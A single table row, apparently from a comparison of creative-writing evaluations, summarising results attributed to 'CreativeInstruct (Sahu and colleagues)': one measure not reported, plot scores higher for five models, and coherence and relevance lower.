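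| CreativeInstruct (Sahu and colleagues) | Not measured | Higher in plot for all five models | Lower coherence and relevance, mixed on other measures |
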